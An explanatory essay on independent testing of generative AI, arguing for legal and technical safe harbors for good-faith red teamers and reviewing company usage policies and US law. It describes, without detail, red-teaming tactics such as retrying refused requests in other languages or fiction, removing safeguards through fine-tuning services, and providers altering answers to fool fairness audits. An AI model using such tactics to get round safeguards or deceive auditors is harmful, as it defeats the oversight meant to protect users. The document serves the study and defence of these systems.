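# Independent evaluation of generative AI as a norm, and the case for safe harbors

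## What is independent AI evaluation, and when is it a norm?

Independent evaluation of generative AI is the testing of chatbots, image generators and similar systems by people who choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer. These evaluators include university researchers, journalists, artists and civil society groups. Most of them use the same products as the public, often in violation of the company's terms of service. In March 2024, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, presented an open letter that asked AI companies to give good-faith researchers legal protection from being sued for testing the companies' models and technical protection from having their accounts suspended.

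### Benchmarks, red teaming and audits

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence of what it can do, how safely it behaves and what risks it poses. The simplest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps, as set out by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes. The evaluator first decides why to run the test and exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then choose the test items, prompt wording and model settings, run the test and score the output, often with a second language model as the grader. Someone should also read transcripts of failed or odd runs, because a low score can come from a formatting error or a refusal. High scores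 are also misleading if the questions were in the model's training data.

The network's guidance uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for testing as a whole. The term "independent evaluation" uses the wider sense. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted a model as a chatbot user would. Evaluators now also test agents, which are systems that use tools such as web browsers and decide their own next steps.

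The term "red teaming" comes from computer security, where an organisation authorises a team to attack its systems as an adversary would. In AI, it means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to reveal its flaws, with or without the company's consent. Red teamers don't work from a fixed set of questions. They might ask a chatbot for instructions it should refuse, then try again in another language or inside a fictional story until an attempt works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that benchmarks make standardised comparison possible, but testers have found many of the high-impact risks through red teaming and watching systems in real use.

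An audit requires more access than red-teaming a chatbot, which anyone with an account can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the company operating it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. The audits it proposes combine both, hold the company to relevant standards and rely on secure access to non-public information, so they can't be done unless the developer opens its records. The post announcing the open letter uses the word more loosely, treating outside testing of released models as a form of auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as an audit, even though it has played a critical role in exposing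 weaknesses.

### First-, second- and third-party evaluation

An evaluation's independence depends on the tester's relationship to the developer. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel place evaluations on a spectrum from in-house work to research done without any contract, with grey areas in between.

First-party evaluation is testing by the developer. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be more capable in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, to estimate the most harmful model a malicious user could make from it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes both this exercise and the company's second-party evaluation, which is testing by outsiders under contract. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their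 own, tested GPT-5 in this way. OpenAI has such testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

Third-party evaluators work without a contract. For example, the artist Reid Southen tested the image generator Midjourney and reported, with Gary Marcus, that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied the open letter.

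Labels such as "third party" are a poor guide to an evaluator's independence because their meanings vary. OpenAI calls its contracted testers "third party". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include a colleague from another department. *Outsider Oversight* explains that in conventional auditing, a second-party auditor acts for the other side of a contract, such as a government agency buying software, while a third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent firm or person hired specifically for the audit. It is more useful to ask who chose the evaluation method and who can stop publication of the results.

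Independence from the developer may still not be enough. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say evaluators must also be free from undue influence by whoever supplies their computing power and model access. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests and sustain the work. Their opening case is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, whose staff wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint international exercise in 2025 and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors but had no evident authority over the evaluation.

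### Before release and after

Outside evaluators can test a model before release only if the developer invites them. Those invited can get access that ordinary users don't have. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, in some cases with the safety measures removed, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning as it worked. Testing at this stage also gives developers a chance to fix problems before launch, and Brundage and colleagues report that they did so after government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States found safety problems.

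An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, though, because the company keeps adjusting the model and the software around it, and people find uses that nobody tested. Tests of a released product cover the version that millions of people are using, and a flaw found there may already be doing harm. The open letter concerns this kind of testing, which in principle anyone with an account can do.

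### Why chatbots are harder to watch than social media

A researcher who studies a social network can read the many posts that are public, though platforms have made this difficult with account suspensions and cease-and-desist letters. With a chatbot, only the user and the company can see a conversation, so an outsider cannot count how often a system gives bad medical advice to the people who ask for it. The researcher has to produce the evidence by prompting the system, and the prominent models require an account, unlike a search engine. Longpre and colleagues (2024) point out that this gives developers comparatively more control over who has access. The company can see which account is sending the prompts and can close it.

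A company could also, in principle, give a tester it recognises different answers from those it gives other users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines fairness audits that compare how often a system decides in favour of each of two groups, and finds that changing a few answers may be enough to hide a bias. If the smaller group has 50 people, changing five answers moves its rate of favourable decisions by ten percentage points.

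### The rules that testers work under

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a chatbot will write hate speech when asked indirectly. The company's usage policy, which sets out what people may use the system for, probably forbids the test. Under the terms of service, which legally bind every user, the company can close the account of anyone who breaches that policy, or sue them. The same rules apply to someone who wants to post the hate speech.

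The concept of good-faith research distinguishes these two people. In 2022, the US Department of Justice defined it for computer security as testing done solely to find or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote security or safety. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues extend the definition to any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally disallows, so the hate speech experiment would qualify.

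A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules on how outsiders may test a system, report what they find and make it public. Researchers submit a flaw report, a structured account of the unwanted behavior and how to reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* uses a broad definition of "flaw" that includes behavior even if it involves no attacker and has not yet harmed anyone.

A safe harbor is a company's promise to protect researchers who keep to those rules. Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue or threaten them. Under a technical one, it promises not to suspend or restrict their accounts, and to provide review and appeal if it does so anyway. Without either, the researcher may drop the hate speech study, try something milder or withhold the results. A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences leads people to abandon, narrow or delay useful research in this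 way.

### What makes a practice a norm

The post announcing the open letter predicted that safe harbors would "significantly improve ecosystem norms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) rejects two everyday definitions of a norm, as what most people do and as what they think is right. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do it whether or not anyone else did, so toothbrushing is a habit. The second definition fails because people often don't act on their beliefs about how one should behave.

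The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact account in *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

- They know that R exists and applies in situations of type S.
- They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. For some people the second belief has to include the possibility of sanctions, which range from gossip to ostracism.

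People follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Norms are specific to a population, so academics may have one that companies lack. A norm can also exist without anyone following it, because people who are willing to follow it will stop once they believe that others have stopped.

In Bicchieri's account, norms matter most when they conflict with self-interest, as a norm of outside testing would. A company that tolerates such testing risks bad headlines and lawsuits, which a rival can avoid by shutting testers out. If a company considers only its narrow interests, it does better to shut them out whatever the others do, even if all would gain from the public trust that open testing might bring. In Bicchieri's model, a norm changes these preferences. A company that follows the norm most prefers that everyone keep the rule, then that nobody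 keep it, then that it alone break it, and lastly that it alone keep it. Such a company would tolerate outside testers as long as it trusted its competitors to do the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival, less demanding account by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, in which a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. On this account, a widely signed public letter is good evidence of a norm among the kind of people who signed it. Bicchieri's account also requires evidence that these people expect one another to act on the principle. Researchers' signatures cannot establish a norm among companies on either account.

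Three claims are easily confused: that outside testing happens, that companies and researchers ought to accept it, and that they do accept it. The Midjourney case shows that it happens. Whether people ought to accept it is open to argument, which usually starts from the complaint that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, made that complaint at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

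Whether they accept it depends on what researchers and companies expect of each other, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that impressions of even basic norms varied widely, such as whether a tester should notify a company before publishing. Their evidence came from informal discussions with colleagues who had done such research, so it left out people deterred by the uncertainty. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that independent third-party evaluations "play a critical role" in safety. But the testing it had described under that name six months earlier came with contracts and a right of approval, so the statement is better evidence that companies accept invited testers than that they accept people like Southen.

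Formal rules shape what people expect, though they are not social norms in Bicchieri's sense. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 relevant provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and some offer a choice and count as both. A company guided by these provisions would mostly expect to assess itself.

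## Why should outsiders test AI systems at all?

The case for outside testing rests on four claims:

- Developers have reasons to overlook bad findings about their own systems, or to keep them quiet.
- No internal team can cover all the languages, uses and users of a general-purpose system.
- The public and regulators need evidence that they can check.
- Outsiders' findings lead to fixes.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has good reason to expect outside testing and to want protection for the people who do it. Longpre and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, and a Stanford HAI brief on their paper calls third-party evaluation "a cornerstone" of efforts to reduce the risks of AI. The evidence is fairly good for the claims about motives, coverage and checking, but much thinner for the claim about fixes.

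### Conflicts of interest

Much of the research on whether people can fairly judge whoever pays them comes from accounting. US law requires publicly traded companies to hire outside auditors to check their financial reports. These auditors have sometimes failed badly. The energy company Enron collapsed after it lowered its previously reported profits by $650 million, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounting.

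*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) traced audit failures to auditors' dependence on their clients. The managers being audited hire and fire the auditor, and a client is more likely to switch firms after a critical report. Auditors often later take jobs with their clients. Audit firms also sold other services, such as consulting, which by 1999 made up 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits.

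An auditor in this position can go wrong without being dishonest. Moore and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressure that most professionals don't notice. Research has found that professionals, like laypeople, look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have a stake in and examine contrary evidence more harshly. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are hiding the problem together. The threat of a lawsuit may not prevent this, because it is distant and uncertain while the client's displeasure is immediate.

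Experiments support the psychological part of this account. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed participants' judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

The evidence from real audits is weaker. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and that studies disagree about whether large consulting fees bias auditors. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier.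 That may be right about how to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't settle what the data show.

A developer's own safety staff are closer to the company than any auditor is to a client, since the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions. But an audit client wants a clean report, while a company that pays for a red team presumably wants it to find flaws before customers do. Pressure from the company is more likely to affect what happens after a flaw is found, such as whether the finding delays a launch or is published. Arthur Andersen had an internal group that was supposed to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

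Some people inside AI companies have described this pressure. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers. One said companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common this is, but they are some evidence, because the speakers had no obvious reason to make their own industry look worse than it is.

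AI developers do disclose some risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements about AI risks by the world's 1,000 largest companies, estimates that 62% of them acknowledged none, and that developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. Companies in general rarely mentioned the most severe risks, apart from weapons and cyberattacks. Voluntary openness may also not last. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

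There is good evidence that developers have a motive to present their systems favourably and that this motive affects what they publish, but far less evidence on how often they miss or conceal a serious flaw.

Outsiders have interests too. An academic benefits from a striking result, and a campaign group benefits from one that supports its cause. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. The usual reply is that outsiders have different biases, so they can catch one another's mistakes, whereas everyone on an internal team answers to the same employer. They can do this only if there are many evaluators and they don't all share a funder or an outlook. For similar reasons, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding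 Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to admit several organisations with differing viewpoints.

### The limits of an internal team

Even a developer with no conflict of interest would struggle to test a general-purpose system thoroughly. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users when Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper. They argue that a company's safety team may not be large or diverse enough to represent the people who use its products around the world.

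Outside researchers have uncovered many flaws in released systems. Some involved languages with little text available for training. Another let customers remove a model's safety measures without detection, through services meant for adapting the model to their own needs. Reid Southen, as an artist, was well placed to recognise other people's work in Midjourney's images. As far as outsiders can tell, these were the first public reports of the flaws. The companies may have known about some of them already, but if so, they had neither fixed them nor told their users.

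Reuel and colleagues offer the largest comparison of what developers and outsiders cover. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came purely from third parties, 17 came purely from developers, and in the other 20 a developer reported on its own model and on other companies' models. The researchers looked for seven subjects:

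- bias and stereotypes;
- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- differences in performance between groups of people;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3. A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 if it said only vaguely that the company checks for it, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. In a selection of developers' release reports, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

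The gap is real, but the way the studies were selected exaggerates it. Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party studies on these seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a study was very unlikely to score 0 on its own subject. They included developers' release reports regardless of what the reports covered, and gave them a 0 for every subject they left out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, so a badly designed test can earn a 3 if it is described well.

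Comparing the developers' own scores over time avoids this problem. Reporting on environmental costs averaged 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Lack of know-how is a poor explanation for why companies that once published such information no longer do. But average scores for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, although the later figure covers only 11 models.

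Outside evaluations have gaps too. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties hardly covered them either, because they need the company's help to find out who did the work and on what terms. Outsiders face the same problem with energy use. One interviewee complained that some suppliers of computing power won't even disclose a data centre's zip code. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, so less prominent systems get little attention from anyone. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so their figures don't show who is better at finding those.

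### "Companies know their systems better"

Developers know more about their systems than outsiders, which is a serious objection to relying on outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Third parties may confirm the results or supplement the company's expertise "where appropriate". A commentary in Fortune (2026) agrees that most expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones, is inside the companies, but calls for that to change.

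External evaluators also often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most have had no access to a developer's live internal systems, so they struggle to judge whether its internal safeguards are sufficient. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims that a company won't lose control of its models.

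These are good reasons to give some evaluators more access, but not to discourage testing through ordinary accounts, where the gap in knowledge matters less. Someone who knows Kiswahili and some medicine can test how a chatbot answers medical questions in Kiswahili, because they see the same answers as any other user. They can recognise bad answers without inside knowledge, although it would help to explain them.

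Auditors faced the same argument. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues report that many people inside and outside accounting thought a firm with deep consulting ties to a client was better equipped to audit its complicated accounts. Such a firm may well have been better equipped, but the ties that gave it this knowledge also gave it a reason to please the client. OpenAI itself said in November 2025 that outside evaluations "protect against blind spots". It asks outsiders to review its methods as well as its models, and has specialists try the models on tasks from their own fields.

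### Evidence that others can check

People who choose an AI system, or write rules for one, usually rely on the results in the developer's own documents. Rerunning the tests takes money and computing power, and the documents often lack the necessary detail. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), a submission to the US government's AI Safety Institute, cites a May 2024 index of company transparency in which only three of 14 major developers had evaluated their models for intentional harm in a way that outsiders could reproduce. According to the submission, a description of the method is often not enough, because small details of how someone runs a test can change the result. Outsiders also need things like the code and the test data.

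Developers have published more since then. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares how three of the most detailed model reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The companies had disclosed enough for outsiders to assess the reporting against a common standard. That is useful, but a reader still can't tell whether a company ran a test as described or would get the same result again.

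It is also hard to check whether companies keep their promises. Many publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these documents from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54%. Low scores are perhaps natural in a young field, but many commitments were also too vague for a reader to determine whether the company had kept them, which is more damaging to accountability.

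The need for checkable evidence is the best supported part of the argument because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even an honest company has to give the public some reason to believe it, and a test that others can repeat is a better reason than a good reputation.

Outside tests often fail this standard too. Testers usually can't keep a fixed copy of a commercial model, so a test may be impossible to repeat after an update. When a chatbot refuses a request, testers may not know whether the model or a separate filter blocked it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about the state of the science. More access won't automatically fix these problems, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* suggests.

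Developers' own tests share many of these weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues found reports of internal red teaming "largely irreproducible", so the objection is no reason to prefer developers' tests. It is better to hold both to the same standard. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that readers learn little from even a rigorous evaluation if the evaluator reports it selectively or obscurely. An outsider who publishes the date, the model version, the prompts and the full results, including failed attempts, gives others a fair chance to find mistakes. Some of this information may have to stay private if it would help an abuser, which makes the finding harder to check.

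### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues, looked for evidence of this. They read 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

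Most of these did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the findings they assessed, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each of those, they looked for a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

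| What the researchers looked for | Findings examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A specific, proportionate and publicly attributed company response | 179 | None for 154 (86%) |
| Uptake in public policy | 211 | Documented for 40 (19%) |

Only one of the 40 cases of policy uptake involved binding action.

The 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of significant findings that companies ignored, and the true share may be much lower. It includes any flaw that a company fixed quietly, or whose fix it announced without crediting the outsiders. Companies have reasons to do both, since customers would learn from a public acknowledgement that the product was unsafe, and it might lead to a lawsuit. Government institutes often test models before release, and the fixes that Brundage and colleagues described in those cases could easily go unrecorded. No matching figure exists for flaws that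 companies found themselves, so nobody can say whether companies respond less often to outsiders' findings.

Even so, the result is awkward for advocates of outside testing. If findings regularly led to fixes, there would probably be more than 25 documented cases out of 179. When developers fix flaws without saying so, users also can't tell whether a known flaw is still there. Outside findings sometimes lead to fixes, but the public record doesn't show that they do so reliably.

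Some critics argue that evaluations do harm. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. It also objects that evaluations move the burden of proof away from the companies. If outsiders are responsible for showing that a model is dangerous, a company can treat their failure to do so as permission to release it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* is more supportive of third-party assessment, but warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

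The burden-of-proof objection is strongest against schemes that treat a passed test as clearance, and weaker against a norm that lets people test released products and publish what they find. A regulator can require a company to prove that its system is safe and still want outsiders to check the proof for mistakes. Published findings can also help even if the developer does nothing, because a hospital can choose another product and a legislator can cite the evidence.

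Researchers at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. Their results support requiring companies to respond to outside testers more strongly than they support protecting those testers.

### The risk of helping abusers

Publishing a flaw can help people who want to exploit it. A researcher who shows that a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon informs the public but may also make the explanation easier to get.

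Longpre and colleagues propose rules borrowed from computer security. Researchers would report a flaw to the company promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies. Longpre and colleagues also point out that a company's rules may deter conscientious researchers from studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit.

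This is a good answer when the company can fix the flaw in time. Developers of ordinary software can often patch a flaw, but a weakness in a language model may survive several attempts at repair because users can phrase the same request in so many ways. If the model's weights are available to download, the company can't recall the copies people already have. Judging by the Belfer Center's figures, a researcher who has waited 90 days may also have no public record to show whether the flaw is still open. Researchers can sometimes publish the general finding and withhold the prompts that produce it, though this makes the result harder for others to check.

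Deeper access brings other risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, covers theft of intellectual property, tampering with models and adversaries using them as weapons, and proposes a way to match security precautions to the kind of access. These risks are greatest when an evaluator can reach the model's weights or a company's internal systems. Someone testing a chatbot through an ordinary account can't copy the weights, and anyone who wants to misuse the chatbot can already open the same kind of account.

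## What deters outside researchers?

Outside testers risk suspension or a lawsuit because companies' terms usually forbid things testers need to do. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts, but nobody knows how many studies the fear of suspension has prevented.

### How a test breaks the rules

Suppose a criminologist suspects that ChatGPT rates people from some ethnic groups as more likely to commit crimes. An obvious test is to describe people who differ only in ethnicity and ask for a prediction about each. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its products to predict, from personal traits alone, whether someone will commit a crime. The criminologist could reply that the people in the test don't exist, and OpenAI might accept that. The same policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", an undefined term that arguably covers the whole project.

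OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set out the penalties for individual ChatGPT users. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account if the user breaches the terms or the usage policies, or if it determines that the user's activity could cause "risk or harm" to the company. An accurate finding that embarrasses OpenAI could fit that description, though the company presumably has abuse in mind. Users can appeal. Most legal disputes go to a private arbitrator, but OpenAI can ask a court to order someone to stop "unauthorized use or abuse".

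A suspension can disrupt much more than one study. If the criminologist also uses ChatGPT to sort interview transcripts for another project, losing the account would halt that work too. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers depend on these accounts for many kinds of AI research, so the risk of losing one may deter them from testing at all. This can happen even if suspensions are rare, because a careful researcher will weigh one risky experiment against everything else they use the account for.

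### Current terms at the main companies

Other companies have similar rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking (wording a prompt so that the model produces something it should refuse) without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with anything from a warning to a permanent ban, and it forbids banned users from using another account. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, forbids jailbreaking and "adversarial prompting". It lets people circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have written consent.

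Most of these companies will allow some testing if the researcher asks first. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and it permits model evaluation and benchmarking as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model. Anthropic lets people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. These routes help the researchers who are accepted, but requiring permission lets a company refuse the studies it likes least.

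Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is more accommodating. It bans manipulating a model into breaking Google's rules, but adds that Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described these exceptions as covering some journalistic and academic work. The criminologist's test would have a good claim to an exception, but the policy provides no way to confirm one in advance. According to Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get past its protections. An automated system has little way of judging the motive behind a prompt.

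The wording of the rules creates further uncertainty. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It found that terms were often very specific in some places and vague or contradictory in others, so researchers had to guess what the company meant. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, while Google's and DeepSeek's had fewer specific clauses. Companies also revise their terms at irregular intervals, so a study that complied when it began may break the rules before it ends. The place where a dispute would be heard also varies. For xAI it is Texas, and for DeepSeek it is Hangzhou, China.

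### Two US laws

A company could sue a tester for breach of contract. Two US federal laws might give it further claims.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Many violations are also crimes. Because a chatbot runs on the company's computers, the company could argue that a tester who jailbreaks it exceeds the access its terms authorise. This argument would be easier to make against someone who opened a second account after a ban, since the company had already revoked their access.

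It is far from certain that a court would agree. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing access they already have. Someone who types unusual prompts into an ordinary chat window has arguably stayed in the part open to them. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can, and it isn't obvious how a safety filter fits into this scheme. A company that sues also generally has to show losses of at least $5,000. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated.

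Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. An AI company could argue that its safety filter is such a technology and that a prompt which defeats the filter circumvents it. The copyrighted work might be the company's own software, or a book or picture that the model can reproduce from its training data. This argument would be strained against the criminologist, who obtains only new text about imaginary people, but more plausible against someone who got a model to reveal its training data. Wilful circumvention for financial gain can also be a crime.

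Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software have faced legal threats under the anti-hacking law, and Section 1201's ban on circumvention hindered them enough that they asked for an exemption. A 2023 petition sought an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024. The Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge researchers for good-faith security work, but companies can still sue.

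There is little sign so far that AI companies use these laws against researchers. Longpre and colleagues report several account suspensions but no lawsuit by an AI company against a good-faith tester. Their nearest example is OpenAI's allegation, in its defence against a copyright suit, that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT. The chance of being sued is probably small, but a freelance artist or a doctoral student might still reasonably avoid the risk of having to pay a lawyer to fight a weak claim.

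### Seven companies' policies in 2024

For their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. All seven published rules on what people could use their systems for. The researchers also checked whether each company protected researchers from legal action, explained how it enforced its rules, gave users any reasons when it acted against them, and let them appeal.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explained its enforcement | Gave users reasons | Allowed appeals |
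|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, if testers reported any banned output | No | No | No |

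The protections in the second column mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, and left out problems such as hate speech or misinformation. OpenAI added academic safety research only after reading a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so the company that a finding could hurt most would also judge the researcher who made it. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, ended a user's right to the model if they used its output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

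OpenAI and Midjourney let users appeal a suspension but didn't tell them what they had done wrong, so a researcher would have had to guess what to contest.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a review by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives similar figures for ten developers. Three of the ten disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users some justification when they took enforcement action. The two reviews share several researchers, so they aren't fully independent, but both rely on public documents that anyone could check.

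These policies were hard to reconcile with what the companies said in public. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI later judged that they had carried out this commitment unevenly. OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that it was important that the wider world could evaluate its models. Longpre and colleagues wrote to OpenAI to ask what exemptions researchers had from its usage policy, and received no reply.

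### What researchers reported

Longpre and colleagues also drew six themes from conversations about what it was like to do this work:

- Fear of suspension delayed research or narrowed it. Many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried something, then kept to what those people had done.
- Testers didn't know how much they could publish. Some shared their findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder for others to repeat and kept the public from learning about it.
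- People had a reason to choose safer subjects over more important ones. They might study a fairly harmless prompt attack and leave a dangerous one alone, or test text when images were more likely to cause offence.
- Connections mattered. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get into its access programmes, while people without contacts might never hear back.
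- Norms were unclear, and companies differed so much in how they handled reports that experience with one was little help with the next.
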